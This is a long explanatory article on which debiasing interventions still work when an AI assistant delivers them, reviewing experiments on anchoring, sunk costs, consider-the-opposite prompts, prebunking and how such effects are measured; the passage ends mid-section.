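# Which debiasing interventions still work when an AI assistant delivers them

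## What debiasing means and how its effects are measured

Debiasing is any intervention meant to make a person's judgments or beliefs more accurate by countering a systematic error. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly through training, written instructions, warnings and corrections. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now deliver many of these interventions in conversation, and researchers have begun to measure how well that works.

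In everyday speech, "bias" often means prejudice. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, distinguish this from its meaning in research on judgment, where it is the undue influence of irrelevant information on what people perceive, believe or do. Debiasing in the research sense can target either errors in how people reach a judgment or false beliefs about the world.

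### Errors of process and false beliefs

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defines a bias as a deviation from an objective standard, which may be consistency or reality. A person who prefers $20 today to $25 next week, but $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, is inconsistent because the preference reversed only when the dates moved. When the standard is reality, a bias is a misjudgment in a predictable direction.

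Anchoring happens when a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this in an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Half the participants said whether the United States has more or fewer than 100 births a day, and the other half answered the same question about 50,000. All of them read that the number was random and then gave their own estimate. The true figure is about 9,900. Among people without AI help, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher for those who saw the larger number. Soll and colleagues explain that an anchor leads people to recall information that fits it, so they overlook other possible answers.

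Sunk costs are money, time or effort that people cannot recover, and so should not affect their next choice. BIT asked people to imagine that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the library had a better room for free. Among people without AI help, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid a non-refundable $300 than when they had paid a $30 deposit.

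Confirmation bias is the habit of giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes, as when a doctor who suspects flu reads every new symptom as a sign of flu. It can look a lot like anchoring, but the remedies differ. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a delay or a second reference point may be enough to weaken an anchor, while countering confirmation bias often takes a deliberate search for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

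A person can hold a false belief without making any of these errors. For example, someone who has read only bad sources about vaccines may reason well from them. Soll and colleagues therefore do not count supplying new facts alone as debiasing. The broader definition includes it, partly because an LLM that disputes a claim usually supplies facts and criticises the reasoning in the same reply.

When BIT showed participants an AI's advice on the births question, the gap between the two anchor groups' estimates shrank from about 24,000 to about 2,000. That is a large gain in accuracy, but an LLM can simply state the birth figure, and a person can copy it without changing how they think. When BIT later took the AI away and gave everyone a new sunk-cost problem, the groups that had used the AI did no better than the group that had not.

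### Three interventions

**Consider the opposite** means asking people, as they make a judgment, to come up with their own reasons why it might be wrong. For example, Axt and To suggest that members of a parole board could state why the opposite decision might be appropriate. Nobody has to know the right answer for this to work, so it can be used for forecasts and personal choices. Its weakness is that people can only use the counterarguments they think of.

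Debunking means rebutting a false belief that a person already holds, using evidence that someone else has found. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and works best with a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong.

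Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a misleading technique, and rebuts it, before they encounter it. Psychologists also call it inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes the message as a "weakened dose" of the misinformation. Prebunking can be issue-based, addressing one claim, such as a rumour about a particular vaccine, or technique-based, addressing a trick used in many claims, such as emotional manipulation. In passive inoculation, the message contains the counterargument, while in active inoculation, often a game or a quiz, participants produce counterarguments themselves, which takes much the same mental work as considering the opposite.

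Prebunking and debunking are harder to separate outside the laboratory, because a message about a popular rumour will reach some people who have never heard it and others who have believed it for years.

### What the AI does

An AI can take part in any of these interventions in several ways, so experiments labeled "AI" may have little else in common.

An AI assistant's simplest role is to write a fixed text, which can be the same for every reader or fitted to one person. Readers cannot reply to it, but a human can check it before anyone reads it. Fixed text is also easy to evaluate badly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a system by Malek and colleagues that classified COVID-19 misinformation and generated replies to it. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on stored data, but the researchers did not test whether the replies changed what any user did.

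An AI can also ask questions and leave the answers to the person. BIT built one such assistant on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 and instructed it to withhold solutions and encourage reflection. Its instructions included the sample question "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?", which closely resembles the classic consider-the-opposite prompt. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites experiments in which people who used question-asking assistants reflected more on their own thinking than people whose assistants gave answers. But more reflection does not necessarily mean better judgment. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) had 434 people interact once with ChatGPT and found that biases had less impact on their decisions afterwards. The researchers expected a prompt designed to induce reflection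 to strengthen this effect, but it did not.

The AI's most ambitious role is to argue live, replying to whatever the person says. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds to talk people out of an economic misconception. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used the same basic format against conspiracy theories. No human can check these replies in advance, so the result depends on what the model produces in each conversation.

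### Why a control group is necessary

In many of these experiments, each participant names a belief, called the focal belief, and the AI argues against it. Participants rate this belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. One unit on this scale is a belief point, and the difference between the two ratings is the pre-post change.

This change can be misleading on its own because of regression to the mean. Ratings vary randomly, so when a researcher selects people with high ratings, some of those ratings will be unusually high for that person. Those people's next ratings will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between.

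Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, told them that a group rating was on the screen but that they could not see it, and had them rate the faces again half an hour later. A standard analysis showed the students moving toward the group's opinion, even though they had never seen it. The apparent conformity disappeared once Yu and Chen took the initial ratings into account. Their samples were tiny, but the demonstration doesn't depend on sample size, because the true effect had to be zero.

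The usual remedy is a randomised control group that goes through the same steps without the part being tested. In the study by Costello and colleagues, control participants talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. Belief in the focal conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points among people whose AI argued against the theory, so the argument accounts for roughly 13 points of the drop.

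Comparing two active treatments does not show how much people would have improved without either one. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, points out that similar improvement in two groups does not mean both treatments worked, because both groups might have improved anyway. The experiment by Wyszynski and colleagues has this limitation. It can show which of two ChatGPT prompts is better, but not what people would have decided on a second try without AI.

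### Cohen's d

Belief points are easy to read, but many studies use other scales. Cohen's *d* puts them on a common footing by dividing a difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Jacob Cohen suggested treating a Cohen's d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, values effect sizes mainly because they let scientists compare effects across studies and plan the sample size of new studies.

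Standardized effect sizes are comparable only if studies divide by the same kind of standard deviation, and often they don't. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, largely because only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher could take part, which restricted the first ratings to half the scale. Dividing the drop by the average of the two standard deviations gives the published *d* of 0.54, while dividing by the first alone would give 0.70. In their second experiment, they divided by the standard deviation before treatment and reported an effect of 0.88 against the control group, so part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.88 comes from the choice of divisor. Changes in belief points are safer to compare where they are available.

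### Discernment and general doubt

A person can stop believing false claims by ceasing to believe anything. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend it as the primary outcome for this kind of research:

discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

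Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate true headlines at 70 and false ones at 40 before an intervention, and at 60 and 30 afterwards. A study that showed them only false headlines would report a 10-point improvement. But discernment, the gap between the two ratings, is 30 both times, so people have only become more suspicious of headlines in general. Guay and colleagues argue that such an intervention could do net harm, because people encounter far more true news than false. They also note that this formula involves a value judgment, since it gives believing a true item the same weight as rejecting a false one. Researchers who disagree can weight the two differently, as long as they say so before they collect the data.

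The mix of true and false items also affects scores. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) uses a variant that scores each item from 1 to 5 for accuracy and averages the scores. A participant who firmly rejects everything gets 5 on every false item and 1 on every true one. With equal numbers of each, that participant averages 3, the middle of the scale. With three false items for every true one, the average would be 4, which would look like skill at telling true items from false ones.

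Researchers have disputed whether prebunking improves discrimination or only makes people more sceptical. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) reanalysed studies of two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, and concluded that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a method that measures the ability to tell true items from false ones separately from the general tendency to answer "false". They found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reads this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier analysis, which covered only eight studies. The larger dataset deserves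 more weight, though the earlier concern was reasonable to test.

The two measures can also give different results for AI conversations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that these conversations lowered belief in false claims but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Share retained

Most experiments measure belief minutes after the intervention. The effect often shrinks later, because people forget the correction or forget that its source was credible. The share of the effect retained is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after the intervention.

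Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 10 points compared with a control group, and a month later the difference is 4 points. The share of the effect retained is 4/10, or 40%. Both numbers should be differences from the control group, since beliefs can drift for reasons unrelated to the conversation. It also helps to report the effect in points, because an intervention that retains 90% of a 2-point effect leaves 1.8 points, less than half of the 4 points left in this example.

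Costello and colleagues use "retaining" in another sense when they estimate that a single AI message retained 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. That figure compares the two formats at the same point in time, so it doesn't show how long either effect lasts.

### When people drop out

Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but if more people drop out of one group than another (differential attrition), those who finish may no longer be comparable. An AI that argues with people is a likely cause, since the people it annoys most may be the first to leave.

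A common safeguard is to count everyone who left as unchanged. Suppose 100 people start a conversation with an AI that disputes their belief, and 100 start a control conversation. In the AI group, 20 leave and the other 80 lower their belief by an average of 10 points. In the control group, 5 leave and the other 95 lower theirs by an average of 2 points. Among those who finished, the effect is 10 − 2 = 8 points. Counting the people who left as zero change gives an average drop of 800/100 = 8 points in the AI group and 190/100 = 1.9 points in the control group, so the effect falls to 6.1 points.

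This estimate is cautious but not the worst case. If belief in the claim had instead risen by 10 points for each of the 20 people who left the AI group, the effect would be 4.1.

How much this matters depends on how many participants drop out. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the dialogue group and 2.4% from the control group, and counting those who left as unchanged lowered the estimated effect only slightly, from about 13 points to 12.5. Dropout was a much bigger problem in BIT's study. Of those who started, 94% finished without AI, 83% when the AI was optional, 70% when they had to send it a message, and 65% when it answered with reflective questions. BIT calculated that some of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse if the missing participants had given the most extreme answers. Its anchoring and sunk-cost results are suggestive, but they need to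 be replicated in a study that keeps more of its participants.

BIT attributes the dropouts to the extra time and effort. Other people may leave because of reactance, the anger and counterarguing that arise when they feel their freedom to choose or think is threatened. If a third of users abandon an assistant, it will not debias them, so dropout is a practical problem as well as a statistical one. An intervention therefore works through an assistant only if its users do better than a control group, become more accurate and not just more doubtful, keep the improvement after a delay, and are willing to put up with it.

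## Prompts to consider the opposite

People who make biased judgments are often already trying to be accurate, but they overlook evidence for the other side. Telling them to try harder does little to fix this, but asking them to look for that evidence might help. An AI assistant can ask them to look, find the counterarguments itself and present them, or go straight to a recommendation, and these approaches have quite different effects.

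### The original experiments

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this by having participants judge new evidence on a social issue, where people tend to accept the studies that support their side and find fault with the rest. They also had participants test an impression of someone's personality, where people tend to look for signs that the impression is right. In the two experiments, with 150 participants, they found that getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

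The fairness instruction is a good comparison because it also shows people that the researcher is worried about bias. If participants had only been trying to please the researcher, it should have worked at least as well. A likely reason it did worse is that most people think they are already being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do.

Anchoring is a harder test because little seems to reduce it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports that earlier researchers had offered a prize for the best estimate and had told people which way the anchor would pull them, but neither helped. Their explanation is that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first tests whether the price could be 40,000, and so thinks of a Mercedes or a BMW. If this is right, a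 warning fails because the person is still thinking only of facts that fit the anchor. Asking for reasons against the anchor should work because it brings the other facts to mind.

One experiment tested this kind of prompt on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had more than ten years of experience. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, asked whether a small dent was worth fixing, and mentioned that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, depending on the version. The experts could inspect the car and knew its mileage. Each said whether the experimenter's figure was too high or too low, then estimated the car's value. Before giving their estimates, half of them also heard that a friend of the experimenter had called the figure too high (or too low), and were asked for reasons against the experimenter's figure.

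Without this extra question, the experts who heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who heard the low figure at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. Arguing against the anchor removed about two thirds of its effect, although that fraction is very rough because each group had only 15 experts.

Politeness might explain some of this, since a mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks. Mussweiler and Strack reply that the low figure also had less influence, and that valuing a customer's car more highly than he does wouldn't offend him. They also found that experts who gave more arguments against the high figure tended to give lower estimates, though the correlation was weak and did not appear for the low figure. But the design doesn't rule out that experts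 took the friend's opinion as a hint about the price and moved toward it without thinking of any arguments.

In their second experiment, they asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and how likely it was that Oskar Lafontaine would become an opposition candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, which they believed a device like a wheel of fortune had picked. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

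Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. The gap between the high and low anchors did not shrink reliably in any group. Many students were arguing in the same direction as their anchor, so this doesn't necessarily mean that considering the opposite failed. Among students who argued against their anchor, the usual order of the estimates reversed. Those who saw 80% and listed reasons against the event ended up 0.26 standard deviations below the average estimate, and those who saw 20% and listed reasons for it ended up 0.12 above.

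With about ten students in each group, the reversal could easily be chance, but it fits the theory. Counterarguments push an estimate away from the anchor, and nothing in the procedure keeps them from pushing it past the right answer. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge the related risk that someone who wrongly suspects a bias can make an accurate judgment worse by considering the opposite.

An experiment by Chapman and Johnson, described by Mussweiler and Strack, also provides some support. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The number influenced the estimates of people who listed reasons that fitted it and people who listed no reasons, but not those who listed reasons against it.

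### Averaging two estimates

A person who considers the opposite can keep their first judgment as well as the second. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed averaging the two, as one might average two people's guesses.

Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1810, then 1780. The second guess is worse than the first, but their average, 1795, is only five years off because the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. In general, if the truth is *T* and the first guess is too high by *e*, the average is closer to the truth than the first guess whenever the second guess lies between *T* − 3*e* and *T* + *e*. In this example, that range is 1770 to 1810.

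A second guess is more likely to fall on the other side of the truth if it draws on different knowledge, which the prompt is meant to elicit. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and later asked for a second estimate of each date. About half the students guessed again without further instructions. The rest had to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then give a new estimate.

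First estimates were off by about 131 years. Averaging in a plain second guess reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, and averaging in a guess made after considering the opposite reduced it by 4.1. That was a bit more than half the 7.1-point reduction that averaging with another student's guess would have produced. Of the 50 students who considered the opposite, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

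The gain came from averaging the two guesses, since the second guesses were not reliably better than the first. A person who considered the opposite and then switched to the new answer would have gained little. This suggests having the assistant ask for a second estimate and average the two itself, which doesn't require persuading the user of anything.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that students gave the same answer twice on about 20% of questions in the plain group and 1% in the other. Repeating an answer leaves the error unchanged, and the original analysis used each student's median change across the 40 questions, so many repeats can pull the result toward zero. With a measure that did not depend on repeated answers, the two groups gained about equally.

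Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, concede that the advantage depends on the measure. They defend theirs by arguing that people are reluctant to change an answer and that the prompt is partly meant to overcome this reluctance. That seems fair, but if the benefit comes from getting people to write down a different number, asking them for a different number might work as well, without any counterarguments.

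*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) later raised a more specific problem. In its nine studies, 8,465 participants estimated things like the share of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports, the results of basketball games and stock prices, then made a second, different guess. Before the second guess, some had to say whether their first had been too high or too low, which is close to the third step of the Basel instructions.

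The added question made people more likely to move their guesses further in the same direction, making a low guess even lower. For most questions, whose true answers were not extreme, this reduced the benefit of averaging and sometimes made averaging counterproductive. When the true answer was extreme, it increased the benefit.

Gaertig and Simmons use an example to explain why this can happen. Suppose someone's guesses vary randomly around the true answer of 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first guess is 62%. If the second guess is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the average of the two is closer to the truth than the first guess 64% of the time. But if the person first tries to decide whether 62% is too high or too low, and has no idea which, the second guess is centred on 62% instead, and the average is closer only 44% of the time.

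These studies do not directly replicate the original, because nobody in them had to think of reasons first and the Basel students did not have to record which direction they chose. But they are much larger than the original, and they suggest that an assistant could ask what the user may have overlooked and then ask for a new estimate, without first making the user commit to "too high" or "too low".

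### When counterarguments are hard to find

Asking people for more reasons can backfire. To reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along, psychologists have asked people how things could have turned out differently. When asked for many alternatives, people found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few good ones. They ended up more convinced that the outcome had been bound to happen.

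So a person who searches for counterarguments learns both what they are and how easy they are to find. After one or two reasons, both usually count against the original view, but after a long struggle, the difficulty can outweigh the arguments themselves. The car experts faced a mild version of this difficulty. Those who heard the high price gave an average of 2.67 arguments against it, while those who heard the low price, which was close to what a dealer would pay, gave only 1.33.

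An LLM can easily list ten counterarguments, so it could ask the user for one or two and supply the rest. This would spare the user the struggle of thinking of more. However, the user would be reading those arguments instead of coming up with them, and the older experiments tested people who came up with their own.

### Advice and questions from an AI

BIT's trial compared the two approaches directly. In August 2025, BIT randomly assigned British and American adults to one of four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to chat with Pip, an assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question, and Pip could recommend an answer. The fourth also had to message Pip before each answer, but used the reflective, question-asking version described earlier.

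Each scenario came in two versions that differed in a detail that should have little or no effect on the answer. In the sunk-cost scenario, for example, the participant had already paid either $300 or $30 for a hotel meeting room. The size of the bias is the difference in answers between the people who saw one version and the people who saw the other.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. In the scenario that tested it, participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. A reliable app showed that 15% of drivers on the express route arrived late, against 11% on a route through an industrial area. Participants read that they had taken the industrial route, and that the passenger had either caught the flight or missed it because of a truck. Then they chose a route for the next trip. One unlucky journey is very little evidence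 about which route is better, but without AI, participants whose passenger had missed the flight were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the express route than those whose passenger had caught it.

The decoy scenario offered an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price. This decoy can make the print-and-online subscription look like a bargain. BIT measured how much the share of participants choosing the cheaper online subscription fell when the decoy was included.

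The last scenario was a pair of trolley problems, in which a person can save five people by causing the death of one. In one version the person switches a train to another track, and in the other the person pushes a man off a bridge. People approve of switching the train far more often than pushing the man.

The table shows the gap in each group, calculated from BIT's published regression results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the gap without AI (p < 0.05).

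| Scenario | No AI | Optional AI | Compulsory advice | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | 9,600* | 800 to 2,000* | 19,600 |
| Decoy (percentage points) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Trolley problems (percentage points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

The anchoring result is a range because BIT's chart shows a gap of 2,000 births with compulsory advice, while its regression table implies about 840. By both figures, nearly all of the original 24,000-birth gap disappeared.

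Compulsory advice worked well in three of the five scenarios. It cut the sunk-cost gap by almost half and the outcome-bias gap by about two thirds. When the advice was optional, the improvements were smaller and only the one for anchoring was statistically clear, as one would expect if many people did not ask for advice.

Advice made people more susceptible to the decoy. Without AI, the decoy did not draw people to the expensive bundle, although earlier studies had found that it does. With compulsory advice, the drop in the share choosing the cheap subscription grew from 10 points to 30. BIT does not know exactly why, but its tests of Pip found a likely cause. When the decoy was missing, Pip sometimes described the expensive bundle as a "price anchoring" trick, which pushed people toward the cheap option. When the decoy was present, Pip correctly explained that it was there to make the bundle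 look good, but then recommended the bundle because it compared so well with the decoy.

Pip could name the bias and describe how it works, and still give advice that increased it. People's willingness to follow Pip probably produced both the good and the bad results. In the sunk-cost scenario, Pip told people that the free library room was better whatever they had already paid, and many chose the library. They had a good reason to follow this advice, but relying on Pip means the results depend on how good its advice is in each case. Users who cannot spot the bias in their own thinking may not spot it in the advice either.

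### Why the reflective assistant did so little

The reflective version of Pip made a statistically clear difference only on the trolley problems, where it reduced the gap in approval between the two cases from about 71 points to 56. BIT suggests that Pip's questions led people to notice what the cases have in common and answer them more consistently.

Whether this counts as debiasing is debatable. Consistency is a fair standard when two situations differ only in something irrelevant, like the date of a payment. But BIT notes a respectable moral argument that pushing a man to his death uses him as a means, while switching the track does not. People who accept that argument should treat the two cases differently, so for them a smaller gap would not be an improvement.

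The results on the other scenarios don't establish that considering the opposite fails when an AI asks for it, because some participants may never have had to argue against their own answer. Pip's instructions included a question about the opposite perspective, but it was one example in a list that also covered checking assumptions, drawing on experience and breaking the problem into parts. Pip chose what to ask, and participants could move on after a single message. In the car experiment, by contrast, the experimenter asked each expert in person for reasons against one particular figure.

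On the births question, for example, a person who divides a US population of about 340 million by a lifespan of about 80 years gets roughly 4 million births a year, or about 12,000 a day, close to the true figure of 9,900. The right question could have led people to this estimate. But another example in Pip's instructions, "What do you already know that might help you take the first step?", leaves people to work out most of the steps themselves, and they may not see how to begin. The estimated gap fell from 24,000 to 19,600, but the uncertainty around that change is larger than the change.

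A proper test would have the assistant ask every user for one or two reasons against their current answer, wait for the reply, and then ask for a final decision. It would also need a comparison group whose assistant asked equally long but neutral questions, since slowing people down might help by itself.

### Better answers without better reasoning

After the main scenarios, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems. The first tested sunk costs with a scenario in which participants planned to see a film but then read terrible reviews. Some had already bought a non-refundable ticket, and others had not. The second offered gym memberships with or without a decoy. The biases were just as large in the groups that had used Pip, including the reflective version, as in the group that had not.

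The sunk-cost result is the more informative of the two because compulsory advice had clearly helped with that bias a few minutes earlier. People had read that money already spent should not affect a choice between two rooms, and many had acted on it, but they did not apply the idea to a later choice about a cinema ticket.

This result calls for caution because participants had one short exchange about each bias, nobody told them that a similar problem was coming, and the difference between the groups may have been too small for the trial to detect. Wyszynski and colleagues found less bias after a single session with ChatGPT, but their study had no comparison group without AI. People usually need more than one example to learn to recognise a bias in a new setting, and the trial gives no reason to think that ordinary advice from an assistant is an exception.

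How much this matters depends on whether people will have the assistant the next time they make a similar decision. Someone who asks an AI about every large purchase may not need to recognise a sunk cost, just as someone who always has a calculator may not need long division. Relying on the assistant fails when they decide without asking it. It also fails when the advice is bad, as it was with the decoy, because noticing the mistake would take the skill they haven't learned.

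### What dropout does to these results

Far fewer people finished the trial when they had to use the AI (see the previous section), and the median time to finish rose from about six minutes to almost ten.

People who finished the study were younger and more likely to have an above-average income than those who dropped out. Among finishers, 50% of the reflective group had used an LLM before, compared with 42% of the group without AI. Some of that difference probably arose because people unused to chatbots dropped out of the reflective group.

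If the 30% who left the compulsory-advice group would have been as biased as people without AI, the sunk-cost gap for the whole group would be about 20 points (0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 29), and the outcome-bias gap would be about 17. Both are well below the gaps without AI, so the advice would still have helped. The data cannot rule out the much more pessimistic assumption behind BIT's worst-case calculations, but that assumption is unlikely to hold.

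The attrition table also contains an error. For the group with optional AI, it lists 1,072 people who finished but 1,081 who remained after BIT removed the fastest 5%, which is impossible. The second figure should almost certainly be 1,018, with two digits swapped, because that is 95% of 1,072 and brings the four groups to the reported total of 3,793. The error does not affect the conclusions.

### Thinking first and asking later

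*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied when the AI steps in, which most experiments keep fixed. The 393 participants played city council members in a town with contaminated water. The company responsible had offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of mixed quality, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

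A chatbot based on GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. Some participants had it for the first third of the task, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Half of all participants had 10 minutes for the task and half had 30.

To measure one-sidedness, Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments for and against the offer in each essay and took the difference. An essay with five arguments against and one in favour scores 4. Among people with 30 minutes, the average score was 4.41 without the chatbot and 3.42 with late access to it. The two groups made about the same number of arguments, averaging 5.12 and 5.25 respectively. These averages imply that a typical essay contained about 0.4 arguments for the weaker side without the chatbot and about 0.9 with late access, an improvement of roughly one argument for every two essays.

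The comparison has to account for the number of arguments because short essays automatically score well on this measure. People who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.34, slightly better than the late group, but they also made fewer arguments. When the number of arguments is equal, a lower score means the essay gave more space to the other side.

The researchers saw how this happened by comparing the final version of each essay with the version from just before the chatbot appeared. Of the 48 people with late access and enough time, 15 became less one-sided in the last ten minutes. Eight of these had argued only against the offer. They added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour, all of which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One of them said they had written the essay first and then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons.

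This is close to "consider the opposite", except that the person forms a view and the AI supplies what they left out. But nobody told participants to ask for opposing arguments, and most of the late group did not become more balanced. An assistant that offered opposing arguments unprompted might help more of them.

The benefit depends on having enough time. Among people with only 10 minutes, those with late access wrote the worst essays, averaging 1.86 for the quality and number of their arguments, compared with 3.80 for those who had the chatbot at the start. They got the chatbot with only a few minutes left and often could not use it. Among people with 30 minutes, average scores were highest for those with late access (5.77) and no access (5.76), but the differences between groups were not statistically clear.

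People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of what they had read. They scored 2.03 when summarising the documents from memory afterwards, compared with 2.99 for people who never had it and 2.56 for the late group. Remembering less leaves people with less material for judging a chatbot's arguments.

A balanced essay can still be wrong, because sometimes nearly all the good arguments are on one side. The study shows that late access can make people notice more of the opposing case, but not that they made better decisions.

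### Showing people both sides

An AI can also lay out both cases before the user asks for anything. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people. They wanted to know whether people can check the answers of an AI that knows more than they do, which is hard if people favour whatever answer it gives.

Each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions that would be hard for people without special training, and the model answered three of the four correctly by design. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Participants answered alone, then chatted with the model before giving a final answer. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

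The arguments made people less inclined to defer to the model. Over the conversation, the odds people gave to its answer roughly tripled among those who saw the arguments, compared with a rise of about fivefold among those who did not.

But this made little difference to accuracy. People's final answers were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, with no reliable advantage in how much people improved. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. People who saw both sides were also worse at judging their own certainty, giving probabilities that were, on average, further from what turned out to be true.

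The one clear benefit was that people who had seen both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is what we would expect if the arguments made people more sceptical of the model in general, which would also make them less accurate when it was right. The researchers looked for signs that the arguments helped people recognise the model's mistakes, such as a larger drop in deference when it was wrong, and found none.

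The problem of discernment applies to trust in an AI as well as trust in news. If a model is right three times out of four, general scepticism roughly breaks even at best. As models improve, there will be fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to undermine. An argument for each side is therefore most useful where the AI has no reliable answer, as with many forecasts and personal choices.

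An AI that argues for both sides also spends half its effort on the side the person already favours. The original technique deliberately focuses on the opposite side, because the person has usually thought of the arguments for their own view already.

### A chatbot that asks for the opposite

Hansen and Lind, two students at Aalborg University, built something closer to the original. *When Experts and Students Disagree* describes their chatbot, designed to help doctors predict how well a stroke patient will recover. They wanted to prevent premature closure, which is settling on a conclusion before considering the alternatives. One version reminded users to review the patient's data before asking for the AI's prediction. The other added to the same reminder a prompt to consider other possible outcomes.

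Ten media technology students and three neurologists tried both versions. The students rated the version with the extra prompt as less usable (59.8 against 69.1 on a standard questionnaire), and seven preferred the simpler one. Six noticed no difference between the two. All three neurologists preferred being asked to consider the opposite, and one compared it to a tap on the shoulder from a colleague. They found the reminder to look at the data less useful because they would have done that anyway.

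The study had 13 users and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the prompt reduced bias. It does suggest why the prompt might work for one group and not another. Users can only consider the opposite if they already have a judgment to oppose, as the neurologists did. Most of the students said they had formed no opinion about the patient before they saw the prediction, and one admitted to trusting it blindly.

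None of the neurologists changed their answer, however, and two said the extra check made them more confident in it. That added confidence is reasonable if they looked seriously for alternatives and found none. But a doctor could glance at the prompt, think of no alternatives, and become more confident anyway, like the people in the hindsight experiments who struggled to find alternatives. An evaluation should record confidence as well as accuracy, and check whether confidence rises only when the answer is right.

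### Asking the model whether it could be wrong

A related idea is to have the user question the AI instead. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o prompts known to produce poor answers and followed each with the question "could you be wrong?"

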